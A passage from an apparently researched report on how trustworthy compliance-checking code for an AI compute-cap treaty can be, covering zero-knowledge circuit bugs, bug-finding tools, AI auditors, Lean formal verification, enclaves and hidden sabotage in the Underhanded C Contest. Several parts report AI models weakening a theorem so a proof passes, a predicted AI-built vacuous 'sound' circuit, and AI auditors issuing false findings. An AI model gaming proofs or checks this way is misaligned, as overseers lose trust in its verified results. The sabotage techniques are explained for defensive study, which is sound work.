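The second equation forces b to be 0 or 1. If the arithmetic is modulo 11, an honest prover with x = 7 gets y = 3 and b = 1. But y = 9 and b = 0 also satisfy both equations, because 7 − 18 is −11, which is 0 modulo 11. A dishonest prover could therefore prove that half of 7, rounded down, is 9 instead of 3.

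Static analysis examines source code without running it. The simplest tools look for suspicious patterns, such as a value that the developer assigned with `<--` and never used in an equation. That check would miss this bug because y appears in an equation. A stricter check could flag every use of `<--`, but it would also flag many correct circuits.

Other tools use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations. The tool writes out the circuit's equations twice, with the same input x but separate copies of everything else, and asks whether the two outputs can differ. Subtracting one copy of the first equation from the other gives

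2(y′ − y) = b − b′ (mod 11).

If b is 1 and b′ is 0, then y′ − y must be 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. Adding 6 to the correct answer, 3, gives the false one, 9. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, then each input has only one possible output. But solvers often run out of time on large circuits, and a circuit with only one possible output for each input passes this test even if that output is wrong.

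Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and looks for failures. The tool zkFuzz also alters the program by removing the assertions from the witness generator and replacing some of the calculations, then checks whether the circuit accepts the result. A wrong output that the circuit accepts is a concrete example of a bug, so zkFuzz raises no false alarms.

Random guesses would almost never work in a field with about 2²⁵⁴ elements, so zkFuzz keeps the altered programs that come closest to satisfying the equations and combines them. It also favours values that often cause trouble, such as 0, 1 and numbers just below the modulus. In the halving circuit, setting both x and y to the largest number in the field exposes the bug. Modulo 11, x and y are both 10, so b = 10 − 20 = −10, which equals 1. The circuit allows that value, even though half of 10 is 5. The same choice works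 for any odd prime modulus. A circuit may still have bugs if a fuzzer finds none.

### Six tools and 70 known bugs

Kolozyan and colleagues took their 70 bugs from audit reports and public disclosures. They ran the tools first on each piece of faulty code in a minimal wrapper, then on the original projects, 56 of which still compiled. Each tool had 600 seconds per bug. The table counts a bug as found if at least one tool reported it.

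| Cause of the bug | Found in isolated code | Found in whole projects |
|---|---|---|
| Value assigned but not constrained | 6 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Program logic wrongly translated into constraints | 9 of 18 | 3 of 13 |
| Missing constraint on an input | 10 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Field arithmetic | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Unsafe reuse of a circuit | 4 of 10 | 2 of 7 |
| Specification wrongly implemented | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
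| Circuit design | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Other programming errors | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 32 of 70 (45.7%) | 11 of 56 (19.6%) |

The totals slightly exaggerate the effect of project size, because the 14 bugs that appear only in the isolated-code column were unusually easy, and the tools found 12 of them. Of the 56 bugs that appear in both columns, the tools found 20 in isolated code and 11 in whole projects. Five of those 11 were found only in the whole project, so testing both ways would have found 25 of the 56.

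The tools were best at finding values that a developer had forgotten to constrain and worst at finding design errors. In a circuit that checks a compute cap, they would have a good chance of finding a missing bit constraint in the comparison if someone tested the comparison separately. They would be much less likely to detect that the circuit added up the wrong records, because the equations don't specify which records count under the treaty.

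CIVER, a solver-based tool, found 20 of the 70 isolated bugs. It stopped with an error on 26, ran out of time on 14, and finished without finding the bug on only 10. Two states should therefore agree that a run that stops with an error or times out doesn't count as a clean result.

The evaluation did not measure how often the tools reported bugs that weren't there (false positives). This matters because a tool that flagged every line would find every bug but be useless. Kolozyan and colleagues say only that two tools, Ecne and Circomspect, were much noisier than the others.

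### Why the tools' own papers report better results

*zkFuzz* reports that its tool found 85 of 88 bugs, or about 97%, in a collection of 452 test circuits. Developers had not known about 59 of them, and have since confirmed 39 and fixed 14. The 88 are the bugs that at least one tool in the comparison flagged and the researchers then confirmed by hand. That total leaves out any bug that every tool missed, so the tool's true detection rate could be lower than 97%.

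The same method of counting would raise the scores in the July evaluation. CIVER found 20 of 70 isolated bugs, or 29%. If the total included only the 32 bugs that at least one tool found, CIVER would score 63%, and the six tools together would score 100%.

The collections also contain different kinds of bugs. Of the 88 bugs in the zkFuzz comparison, 58 were in circuits with fewer than 100 constraints. In more than half of the cases, the circuit accepted values that would make the witness generator stop with an error. Two of the rival tools, Picus and ConsCS, do not look for this type of bug, so they were bound to score badly.

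The different time limits probably explain less. zkFuzz had two hours per circuit, compared with ten minutes in the July evaluation, but its fastest version found more than 90% of its bugs within 100 seconds.

In the zkFuzz comparison, Circomspect found 63 of the real bugs but also raised 74 false alarms, so more than half of its warnings were false. That count leaves out its warnings about two standard circuits known to be safe, which the researchers ignored. ZKAP, another static analyser, found 43 of the bugs and raised 41 false alarms. Picus, ConsCS and zkFuzz raised no false alarms.

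### Fuzzers for compilers and zkVMs

Most of these tools analyse individual Circom circuits. Between August and November 2026, researchers published three tools for the compilers that produce circuits and for zkVMs, whose circuits are much larger.

| Tool | Published | What the researchers tested | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liezz | August | Compilers and related software for four circuit languages | 13, of which 7 affect soundness |
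| Zebra | September | Five zkVMs | 11, of which developers have confirmed 6 and fixed 3 |
| Beak | November | Six zkVMs | 14, all confirmed and fixed |

Circuzz, an earlier fuzzer, tested software for the same four languages as Liezz, the tool that mixes values from two honest runs. Circuzz compares circuits that should behave identically. *Fuzzing Processing Pipelines for Zero-Knowledge Circuits* (2024) reports that Circuzz found 16 bugs, 15 of them new. Liezz later found serious flaws that Circuzz could not detect, including one in Noir that earned a $70,000 bounty.

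Watzinger and colleagues also measured how reliably Liezz finds known bugs. They took ten bugs that developers had fixed and ran the tool ten times on the faulty version for each, for up to seven days per run. It found five of the bugs in every run and two in none. It found one soundness bug, in the language Corset, in only one of its ten runs, after more than six days. A single week of fuzzing would therefore have had about a 90% chance of missing that bug.

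Zebra, by Takahashi and colleagues, works with ranges of values instead of single values. It starts with every value that a cell in the execution record could hold, uses the constraints to narrow the range, and splits the range when they can't narrow it further. If it finishes, it either produces a second record that the constraints wrongly accept or shows that none exists for a limited set of inputs. Showing that none exists is stronger evidence than a fuzzer finding no bug, but it does not cover other inputs, the compiler or the verifier.

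Beak looks for places where a zkVM has to treat a value specially, such as division by zero, and alters the witness there. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* tested it on 37 known bugs from audits, public bug reports and an earlier fuzzer, Arguzz. Beak found 25 of them and Arguzz found 5. This is a fairer test than counting only the bugs that some tool found, although Beak's own developers ran it. Beak found all 21 bugs in three zkVMs (Jolt, Nexus and OpenVM) but only 4 of 16 in the other three, which included SP1 and RISC Zero's zkVM. Five of the 12 bugs it missed required coordinated changes to several values, and the other seven involved structures specific to one zkVM.

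Three of the 14 new bugs that Beak found were the same mistake in unrelated zkVMs. All three zkVMs model a processor design in which one register must always contain zero, but each let something overwrite it.

### AI auditors

Kolozyan and colleagues surveyed 36 developers and 12 auditors of zero-knowledge systems. About 85% of each group used interactive language models, and almost as many reviewed code manually. Respondents found AI most useful for limited tasks, such as confirming a suspected bug or checking conventional application code, and trusted it much less to find flaws in circuits and proof systems. Even so, more than 80% expected AI auditing to outperform three-quarters of security researchers within three years. The researchers had approached 200 people, mainly through personal contacts, so the 48 who replied may not be typical.

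The survey also asked which types of flaw existing tools, including language models, adequately cover. About 70% of respondents thought the tools adequately cover underconstrained circuits, but only 15% thought so for flaws in proof systems, and 5% for the code that connects a proof to the rest of an application. The evaluation in the same paper can neither confirm nor refute the majority view on underconstrained circuits, because none of its six tools was a language model.

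The security company zkSecurity has published some of the most detailed results for AI, but it sells an AI auditor, zkao. *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes seven bugs that the company's models found in CIRCL, an experimental cryptography library from the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare has fixed all seven. People at zkSecurity had to check each finding first, and the company doesn't say how many candidates they rejected. The AI's severity rating matched Cloudflare's for two of the bugs, was higher for four, and was lower for one, which the AI rated medium and Cloudflare rated high.

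One of the CIRCL bugs closely resembles the bug that stops the compute-cap total from growing. The library splits a secret key among several people, which requires calculating powers such as 20¹⁶, about 6.6 × 10²⁰. It used a floating-point format that can't represent every whole number above 2⁵³, about 9 × 10¹⁵, so it could silently round larger powers and give people wrong shares of the key. An AI auditor might well notice the same mistake in a compliance program written for an enclave or a zkVM, because such programs are ordinary code.

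Circuits may be harder to audit, although a researcher found the Orchard bug with an AI model's help. Least Authority's *AI Assisted Security Auditing in the Zcash Ecosystem* describes a seven-week audit that used slightly older models on five Zcash code repositories, including Orchard's. The auditors confirmed 47 issues and rated six of them high severity and none critical. They rejected "a significant amount" of duplicates and false positives but gave no rate. They delivered their final reports on 29 May 2026, the day the researcher found the Orchard bug, and their published summary does not mention that bug.

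According to AI Productivity's *AI Auditor Scores 0 Real Findings on Ethereum Smart Contract Security Test*, the non-profit MAGIC Grants paid $5.66 to run V12, an AI auditor from the company Zellic, on a contract that human experts had already reviewed. V12 reported four vulnerabilities, withdrew two of them itself, and was wrong about the other two. This small test doesn't show how many bugs V12 misses, because the contract may not have had any left to find.

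False reports are a bigger problem when AI produces hundreds of them. Unchained's *Volunteer Red Team Says AI Audit Turned Up 85 Critical Bugs* describes volunteers who used AI to search 390 Bitcoin projects. After about 27 hours, they were averaging 2.31 high or critical findings per person per hour, by their own rating. An organiser apologised to the projects' overwhelmed maintainers and said the team was still learning to separate real findings from noise. Under a treaty, each unproven finding could start a dispute, especially if only one state had access to the model that produced it.

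None of these AI audits measured how many bugs the auditor missed. A test of that would have to use code with known bugs that were not in the auditor's training data. It would also need correct code, to count false alarms.

### What a clean report is worth

The July evaluation allows a rough calculation for conventional tools. Suppose a project contains ten real bugs similar to those in the study. If the states run all six tools on the whole project, the expected number left is

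10 × (1 − 0.196) ≈ 8.

Testing each circuit in isolation reduces the number to 10 × (1 − 0.457), or between five and six. This would be practical for a compute cap, which needs few distinct circuits.

A completely clean report is only modest evidence that a circuit is sound. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 20% chance that the circuit contains one bug, and that the tools never flag a correct circuit. After a clean report on the whole project, the chance of a bug is

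(0.20 × 0.804) / (0.20 × 0.804 + 0.80) ≈ 0.17.

Testing alone would reduce it to about 12%. A sensible inspecting state would want much stronger evidence before relying on the circuit for years.

These rates could be too high or too low for a new treaty circuit. The study included only bugs that somebody had already found, and undiscovered bugs may be harder to find. But some developers had probably run similar tools and fixed the easy bugs before the audits, whereas a new circuit would still contain its easy bugs.

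The rates also do not cover enclave firmware, which has different kinds of bugs and needs different tools. The nearest comparison is Intel's TDX 1.5, where a later expert review found flaws that an earlier one had missed, but this does not show what share of the flaws a review finds.

A clean report also loses value as tools improve. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* claims that a three-year-old audit is "almost worthless nowadays in most cases", even if the code has not changed. This is an opinion, not a measurement, and the company profits from repeated audits. But new tools have repeatedly found bugs in software that older tools had already searched. Two states could reasonably agree to retest unchanged code whenever a much better tool appears, and agree in advance what happens to earlier verdicts if it finds a bug.

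## What does formal verification of checking code prove, and what does it leave out?

Formal verification can show, within limits, that code has no bugs left, which testing cannot do. Developers write a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, and a computer checks every step. The proof covers every possible input, but only for the statement that the developers proved and only for their mathematical model of the code. In 2026, reviewers found published proofs that rested on contradictory assumptions or used the specification of the wrong processor instruction. Another project had formalised much of Orchard's cryptography a few weeks before the counterfeiting bug came to light, but the formalisation had not exposed the bug.

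### What the computer checks

Most recent work on zero-knowledge systems uses Lean, a proof assistant in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A verification project in Lean needs four things:

- a specification, which defines what the circuit or program should compute
- a model, which represents the real circuit or program in Lean
- a theorem stating that the model meets the specification, with its proof
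- a kernel, the small part of Lean that checks each step of the proof.

Lean's kernel checks every proof by the same rules, so two rival states could each run it without trusting the proof's author. It does not check whether the specification expresses what the states agreed, or whether the model matches the deployed code. The specification and the model therefore belong to the trusted base, along with the kernel and any axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Gunton (2026) points out in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that a false axiom makes every statement provable. Lean also lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, so reviewers look for any that remain.

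StarkWare, a company that develops both formal proofs and zero-knowledge proofs, warns against confusing them. A formal proof concerns the program itself and hides nothing, while a zero-knowledge proof concerns one run of the program, and a verifier accepts it with a negligible chance of error. For the compute cap, the states would need one formal proof for each version of the checking code and one zero-knowledge proof for each training run.

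### Proving the comparison modulo 97

The soundness theorem for a circuit states that every witness that satisfies the constraints matches a correct run of the specification. For the comparison modulo 97, the specification is simply x ≤ 15, where x is a whole number from 0 to 96. The theorem is then:

For all x, b₀, b₁, b₂ and b₃, if

b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃ = 15 − x (mod 97)

and bᵢ(bᵢ − 1) = 0 (mod 97) for each of the four digits, then x ≤ 15.

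The proof takes three steps:

1. Because 97 is prime, a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. Each bᵢ is therefore 0 or 1.
2. The sum s = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃ is therefore a whole number from 0 to 15.
3. The first equation gives x = 15 − s (mod 97). Since 15 − s also lies between 0 and 15, nothing wraps around, and x is exactly 15 − s. So x is at most 15.

If the developer forgets the bit equations, step 1 fails because it relies on them. No other proof can succeed either, because x = 20 with b₀ = 92 is a counterexample. If the circuit allows seven bits, step 3 fails, because s can now be 92, and 15 − 92 = −77, which is 20 modulo 97. In both cases the person writing the proof gets stuck at the place where the circuit is wrong, so attempting a proof is a good way to look for bugs. Kolozyan and colleagues report that Nethermind found a critical bug in one of Scroll's hash circuits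 while trying to verify it.

A computer could check this small theorem without a proof by trying all 97⁵ combinations of values, about 8.6 billion. Trying every combination is impossible in a field of about 2²⁵⁴ elements, but the proof's three steps work there too. With range checks on both the total and the difference, they would apply to the comparison with 10²⁵.

A proof of soundness does not show that a circuit accepts every valid value. The three-bit circuit that wrongly rejects x = 3 satisfies the soundness theorem, because it accepts only values from 8 to 15. So does a circuit that contains the impossible equation 1 = 0, because nobody can use it to prove anything, true or false. Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen (2026), in *zk.golf*, expect that an AI model told to find the smallest sound circuit would produce one like this. To rule out such circuits, we also have to prove completeness,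 which means that for every x from 0 to 15, some digits satisfy the constraints.

### When the assumptions contradict each other

In July 2026, zkSecurity opened a contest in which entrants submit a circuit for a set task, with Lean proofs that it is both sound and complete. The smallest circuit wins. For each task, zkSecurity wrote the specification and the assumptions, which are conditions on the inputs that another part of the system must guarantee. In announcing the contest, Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen argue that the soundness and completeness theorems together specify exactly the right circuit.

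Some entrants in a contest to formally verify zero-knowledge circuits seem to have used a loophole to avoid the work. According to a short post, *zksecurity launched a lean4 challenge to formally verify zk circuits*, a group called QED Audit took over the leaderboard by making the "if" part of each theorem false, though the post's writer was not sure that this was exactly what happened. The post does not explain how entrants could have introduced a false assumption into a task that somebody else had defined. zkSecurity's announcement can't settle the question because it came before the contest had any entries.

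The statement "if x is at most 15 and also at least 16, then the circuit is correct" is vacuously true of every circuit, because no x meets the condition. If the soundness and completeness theorems both assume this contradiction, even a circuit with the constraint 1 = 0 can be proved "sound" and "complete". One safeguard is to also prove that some ordinary input satisfies all the assumptions at once.

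Assumptions can also be reasonable in one application and false in another. When Zellic verified part of the proof system Plonky2, it noted that an honest prover would be unable to make a valid proof after adding about 2³² (4.3 billion) numbers, but judged that this was not a practical concern. The compute cap involves ten billion records, so a treaty circuit that added them all in the same way could run into the limit.

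### Four ways to obtain the model

If the formal model doesn't match the code, a proof about the model doesn't show that the code is correct, even if the proof passes the kernel's check. Kolozyan and colleagues distinguish four ways of producing the model, each of which requires trusting something different.

| Method | How the model arises | What it adds to the trusted base | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
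| Extraction | A tool exports the constraints from the software that builds the circuit | The extraction tool | OpenVM's instruction circuits |
| Translation | A compiler converts the code or constraints through an intermediate language | The whole chain of conversions | RISC Zero's automated checks |
| Writing by hand | A person or an AI model rewrites the circuit in the proof assistant | The match between the copy and the original | CertiK's model of the zkVM zkWasm |
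| Correctness by construction | Developers write the circuit in the proof assistant from the start | Whatever turns it into the deployed version | Clean, a circuit language inside Lean |

Extraction stays closest to the deployed circuit, but it produces long lists of equations without the programmers' structure, which makes proofs longer and harder to reuse. Translation keeps more of that structure, but the available tools for Rust handle only part of the language and treat some of the most heavily optimised cryptographic code as a black box.

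Developers who write a model of the code by hand usually test whether it matches the original. For the zkVM Jolt, researchers compared their model's tables with the real ones, checking every entry in tables with at most 2¹⁶ entries and a random sample of entries in larger ones. The proof could therefore miss a bug in an untested entry, so some of the uncertainty of testing remains.

Correctness by construction is unattractive to a company with a large existing system, because it would have to rewrite everything. Two states designing a circuit for a compute cap would have no existing system, so they could write the circuit in the proof assistant from the beginning. They would then have no separate model that could come to differ from the circuit.

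### Why the first Orchard proofs missed the bug

By early May 2026, more than three weeks before Taylor Hornby found Orchard's missing constraint, the post *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack* had described six collections of Lean proofs. The proofs covered everything from the elliptic curves up to the components of the circuit. None contained a `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and the post listed every axiom.

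One theorem was about the faulty operation, multiplication of a curve point by the double-and-add method. According to the post, it establishes that the bit-by-bit computation equals standard multiplication. This is true, and the intended computation in Orchard was correct too. But that computation uses one base point at every step, while Orchard's prover filled in separate copies of the point. The theorem doesn't include those copies, so proving it wouldn't reveal that a constraint on them was missing. Similarly, someone could prove that 4 is 100 in binary without checking whether the circuit forces each digit to be 0 or 1.

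The post describes no step that imported the constraints from Orchard's code. Its model of Halo 2, the proof system that Orchard uses, includes copy constraints, the equations that force two values to be equal. The model takes as an axiom that the proof system's check enforces these constraints. That axiom covers only the copy constraints that developers have written, and Orchard's developers had left one out.

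The theorem about nullifiers, which the post presents as a formal proof of double-spend prevention, does not cover the attack either. It states that two coins with the same nullifier under the same key also have the same commitment, the value that identifies a coin, so two different coins cannot share a nullifier under one key. A counterfeiter exploiting Orchard would have given one coin two nullifiers by changing the key. The theorem remains true even when this attack succeeds, because it assumes the key is fixed.

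The post was fairly open about its limits and described its results as covering algebra and the protocol. But a user who read only the title could easily have concluded that the circuit was safe. In 2025, Nethermind had already published a more suitable tool, which extracts constraints, including copy constraints, from Halo 2 circuits into Lean. It might have needed some adaptation for Orchard. A model extracted from the faulty circuit would have had the same gap, so the soundness proof would have failed at that point.

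### The repaired circuit and Ironwood

After the repair, the Tachyon Foundation, a Zcash organisation, hired zkSecurity to examine the Orchard code. Two consultants had one week, starting on 8 June, and spent much of it on a Lean model of the whole circuit that checks an Orchard payment. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026) reports proofs of both soundness and completeness, with no `sorry` and one axiom, which gives the number of points on the elliptic curve. The speed of this work shows how much AI has reduced the effort it takes.

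The team worked quickly partly because it translated the circuit into a model by hand, with AI assistance. Nothing mechanically connects the model to the original Rust code, and zkSecurity acknowledges that it could have accidentally verified a different circuit. People had reviewed the specification of the complete circuit, but not all the specifications of its parts.

In the audit, an AI-written translation of a circuit left out one of the circuit's bugs. The circuit is for Sinsemilla, a hash function that Orchard uses. When the message is empty, the circuit leaves one coordinate of the result unconstrained, so a soundness proof for the original component would have been impossible. The translation required every message to have at least one piece, which removed the bug and allowed the proof to go through. This did no harm, because Orchard never hashes an empty message. But an AI model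 translating the old Orchard circuit might have made a similar change by using a single base point throughout, which would have fixed the counterfeiting bug in the translation while leaving it in the original.

zkSecurity still thinks its process would very probably have exposed any flaw in the complete circuit, and said it was working on a version with a mechanical link to the code and reviewed specifications at every level. On 7 July, Zcash's founder, Zooko Wilcox, said that the developers were close to a mathematical proof that the latest shielded pools had no undetectable counterfeiting bugs. The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026) attributes the progress to AI, which the developers said had cut years of work to weeks. The claim referred to Ironwood, Orchard's replacement. How much Ironwood's proof is worth depends heavily on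 whether its developers finished the mechanical link, since the kernel accepts a proof about a faithful model and a proof about an unfaithful one equally readily.

Wilcox's claim also covers more than a theorem about a circuit does. The flaw Ariel Gabizon found in Zcash in 2018 was in the proof system, so even a perfect circuit would not have prevented it. The ordinary software that runs the network must be correct too. Runtime Verification's *Grant Application*, a proposal to verify parts of the Zcash node program Zebra, notes that a bug in Zebra's arithmetic for amounts of money could create or destroy ZEC. In a treaty, the corresponding software would receive the proof, check which records it refers to, and show the inspecting state a "pass".

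### How many instructions had SP1's developers verified?

A zkVM has a circuit for each group of processor instructions, so a natural goal is to prove that each circuit carries out its instructions correctly. In October 2025, Succinct, the company behind SP1, said in *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* that it and Nethermind had formally verified all the core circuits of a new version, which covered 62 instructions. Seven months later, Gunton, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, reported that 51 of the 62 had complete and correct proofs.

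| Type of instruction | Claimed | Properly proved | Problems with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem had contradictory assumptions |
| Jumps and branches | 10 | 7 | Two had no theorem, and one theorem excluded valid inputs |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six proofs were unfinished, and one instruction had no theorem |
| Total | 62 | 51 | |

The contradictory theorem concerned an instruction that compares a number with a constant. Because of a copying mistake, it assumed that the same cell of the circuit was both 0 and 1. Lean correctly accepted the proof, because anything follows from a contradiction. The circuit turned out to be correct, and the intended theorem was easy to prove once the mistake was fixed. Four of the unfinished memory proofs were for instructions that load two or four bytes, but they used the specification for loading one byte.

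The theorem that excluded valid inputs left out some that SP1 mishandled. It concerned JALR, an instruction that jumps to an address the program calculates. RISC-V, the processor design that SP1 follows, requires the processor to set the last binary digit of that address to 0 before jumping, but SP1 skipped this step. The theorem assumed that the calculated address was already a multiple of four, so it did not apply to the inputs that triggered the bug. The standard RISC-V test suite exposed the bug. SP1 passed the rest of the suite, except for one instruction it had never implemented. The bug affected completeness, because it made the prover crash on valid programs, but it could not let a false statement pass. Compilers rarely produce such programs, and Succinct soon fixed the bug.

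One of the axioms, that an optional memory-protection feature is switched off, matters more for a treaty. With the feature on, the circuit can execute instructions without checking that they belong to the loaded program, and the theorems do not apply. The setting is a public value, so an inspecting state could reject any proof made with the feature on, but it would have to know that the theorems depend on the setting.

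Even after Gunton's recount, the fifty-one verified instructions are a substantial achievement, and Succinct's announcement did list several of its assumptions. But the kernel had accepted all of the completed proofs, and finding the gaps took a person who read the theorems closely and an AI-assisted audit that compared each theorem with the RISC-V specification.

### From single steps to a whole zkVM

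Each SP1 theorem covers one step of a program. For an addition, this means that if the modelled processor is in the right state before the step, it is in the right state afterwards. Adding ten billion chip records takes many billions of steps, and each has to start from the state the previous one left. If a dishonest prover could make the program read back an old value of the total, every addition would be correct but the final total would be too low. SP1's theorems don't rule this out, because they assume that memory is consistent and that the separate circuits fit together properly.

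Other zkVMs have similar gaps. Kolozyan and colleagues found in July 2026 that developers had proved the soundness of instruction circuits for many zkVMs, but that no zkVM had a proof covering the whole system.

| Part of the zkVM | What a proof would have to establish | Progress by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction circuits | Every accepted step follows the processor's specification | Proved for many zkVMs |
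| Special circuits for costly operations, such as hashing | Every accepted result is correct | Proved for a few, sometimes only in part |
| Memory and lookup arguments | The separate steps form one consistent run | Almost entirely unverified |
| Proof system | Nobody can feasibly prove a false statement | Work on individual building blocks, not yet connected to production code |
| Verifier | It rejects every invalid proof | Largely unverified |
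| Witness generator and prover | Every honest run produces a valid proof | Research prototypes |

The best result for a verifier was a proof that the one used by ZKsync Era, a network that settles on Ethereum, matched a specification. But nobody had proved that a verifier meeting that specification would be sound.

Attackers can target the layers that haven't been verified. No theorem about instruction circuits covers the Fiat–Shamir flaws that OtterSec (2026) found in six zkVMs. Jolt is an even clearer example. Researchers had formally verified the tables that define its instructions, but zkSecurity's *Breaking Jolt’s Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim* describes a missing check elsewhere in the system. The verifier accepted an intermediate value from the proof without checking that it followed from the previous message, so a forger could combine two internally consistent parts into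 a proof of a run that never happened. The developers quickly fixed the bug.

Developers are filling in the table piece by piece. *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* (Sun, 2026) describes proofs for two circuits dedicated to computing hashes. The company extracted the constraints from its production code, took the specifications from published US standards, and had an AI agent write the proofs. Verifying these circuits is useful because compliance-checking code would probably rely on such circuits to check commitments and signatures. zkSecurity reports that an Ethereum Foundation project aims for bug-free zkVMs for Ethereum by 2027.

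### Proofs about enclaves

The compliance program in an enclave is ordinary code, which researchers have been verifying for decades. Trying to prove that the program always returns the exact sum of its records would have exposed the 32-bit total that stops growing. Proving that the enclave protects the program while it runs is harder.

Komodo, a research system from 2017, showed on a small scale that an enclave's protections can be formally verified. Its designers, at Microsoft Research and two American universities, moved most of an enclave's work out of the hardware and into a small monitor program for Arm processors. They proved that the monitor met its specification, and that a hostile operating system could neither read an enclave's secrets nor interfere with its data. The proof assumed that the processor's behavior matched their model. It covered a single processor core and left out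 side channels such as timing, through which a program can leak data indirectly.

In 2022, researchers at Columbia University and Arm verified a prototype of the firmware that separates protected virtual machines in Arm's enclave design. Their proof allowed for several cores running at once, which real servers need but which makes a program much harder to reason about. It still assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

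VeriSMo, from 2024, is the closest example to the enclaves that a treaty might use. It is a security module that runs inside a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. Its developers proved that it protects the rest of the virtual machine from a hostile hypervisor, provided that AMD's hardware and firmware work correctly. EntrySign, Fabricked and Mior all violated that condition. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't guarantee that protection on an affected server.

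Amazon Web Services has brought this work into commercial use with its Nitro Isolation Engine, a small, formally verified part of the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on its newer Arm servers. Because Amazon designs and owns those servers, a customer relying on the proof has to trust that they run the verified code. An inspecting state would have to trust its rival in the same way if the rival owned the server. No proof about the software would stop a physical attack on memory such as DDRop.

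### Is formal verification a lasting remedy?

The argument for formal verification has become stronger as AI models have become better at finding bugs. New tools can find bugs that earlier tests missed, but they can't invalidate a correct theorem about a faithful model. Sun claims that the guarantee from formal verification holds however powerful attackers' tools become. This is a fair description for the hash circuits if the trusted base is sound. An attacker with better tools would have to look for a mistake in the extraction, the specification or the unverified layers, where one may well exist.

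AI has also made proofs much easier to produce, and the kernel removes most of the risk of relying on it by rejecting bad proofs. The main remaining danger is that the model changes the theorem into one that is easier to prove, as the AI-written translation did with empty messages. OpenVM's developers therefore use a separate program to compare each finished theorem with the statement they asked for. This works only if people have read that statement carefully. *VEIL*, which Dalal, Hemo and colleagues wrote to help people check another AI-written formalisation, warns that nothing formally guarantees that the Lean statements match the researchers' own paper or any implementation.

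Keeping proofs up to date is a serious problem for commercial systems. Some zkVMs have several new versions a year, and Kolozyan and colleagues found that a number of published proofs concern code that is already out of date. RISC Zero reruns one of its automated checks whenever its developers change the code, but long proofs written by people or AI models are much harder to redo after each change. This would be less of a problem for a treaty, because the states would want the checking code to change as rarely as possible. They could spend months verifying one small circuit and then leave it unchanged.

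For the compute cap, two states could reasonably insist on soundness and completeness theorems for the circuit, and on a model derived directly from the deployed constraints. They could not yet insist on the same for a complete zkVM, because nobody has proved such theorems for one. Even a small circuit needs a proof system and a verifier, which are still mostly unverified, so tests and expert review would remain necessary. Ordinary tests can also find bugs that a theorem's assumptions exclude, as the JALR bug shows.

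A proof can't check whether the specification itself is right. A proof that the robodebt software followed its rules could have been valid even though the rules were wrong. Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen argue that reviewers should read specifications and stop reading constraints altogether, because a specification can be written naturally, without the tricks that make a circuit efficient. They are right that people's attention is most useful on the specification, but it is too early to stop reading constraints while so many models are made by hand. For the compute cap, the specification might fill a page or two, and every choice the negotiators made, such as whether repeated work counts, would appear in it as a line of mathematics. Experts on both sides would have to read each line against the treaty text.

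## Could one side plant a flaw that looks like a mistake?

A skilled programmer can hide a deliberate flaw in a short checking program and make it look like an ordinary mistake. The closest test on record is the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers sabotaged the software for a fictional nuclear disarmament treaty. Scott Craver, an engineering professor at Binghamton University, ran it with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction. *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports more than 40 entries.

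### A warhead check with a hidden flaw

In the contest's scenario, inspectors scan a warhead before its owner destroys it, to confirm that it contains real fissile material such as plutonium. The scan produces a gamma-ray spectrum, which lists how much radiation the detector counted at each energy. The spectrum would reveal secrets about the weapon's design, so the two countries agree to have a program compare it with a reference and output only "yes" or "no". Compliance-checking code for an AI treaty would do the same job with chip records.

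Entrants wrote the comparison in the programming language C. The code had to work properly almost all the time but accept a fake warhead under conditions the host country could arrange. Entries earned more points if the code was short and readable, and if the author could plausibly call the bug an innocent error.

About a third of the entries used NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0. Any less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so a program that outputs "no match" if the score is below a threshold and "match" otherwise will output "match" when the score is NaN. For the same reason, a compute-cap program that reported a violation only when the total was above 10²⁵ would pass a total of NaN.

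Few of these entries made the shortlist, partly because C programmers are quick to notice a division with no check for zero. Some entrants added a check that didn't work. In one entry, a function was supposed to set an error flag when it met invalid data, but because of a missing `&` it changed only its own copy of the flag. Another entry relied on the rounding error that can stop a compute total from growing. One difference between the two spectra was so large that adding the smaller ones didn't change the total. The program then subtracted the large difference as an "outlier", leaving a total of zero.

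### How the winning entry worked

In *Faking Fissile Material*, the winner, Linus Åkesson, describes the aim as code that would pass a review and whose covert behaviour could plausibly be explained away as a bug. His program has 66 lines in three files. It stores each spectrum as a list of 8-byte numbers, a format that a shared header file names `float_t`. The file that compares the spectra does not include this header and instead gets `float_t` from C's standard mathematics library, where it usually means a 4-byte number. The comparison code therefore reads each 8-byte number as two 4-byte ones.

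This helps a cheater in two ways. The comparison reads the right number of entries but at half their proper size, so it stops halfway through the spectrum. It also misreads the values. 10 becomes about 2.56 and 1,000 becomes about 4.48, so a hundredfold difference shrinks to less than twofold. The leftover half of each number is zero in both spectra, because radiation counts are whole numbers of moderate size, so it doesn't affect the result.

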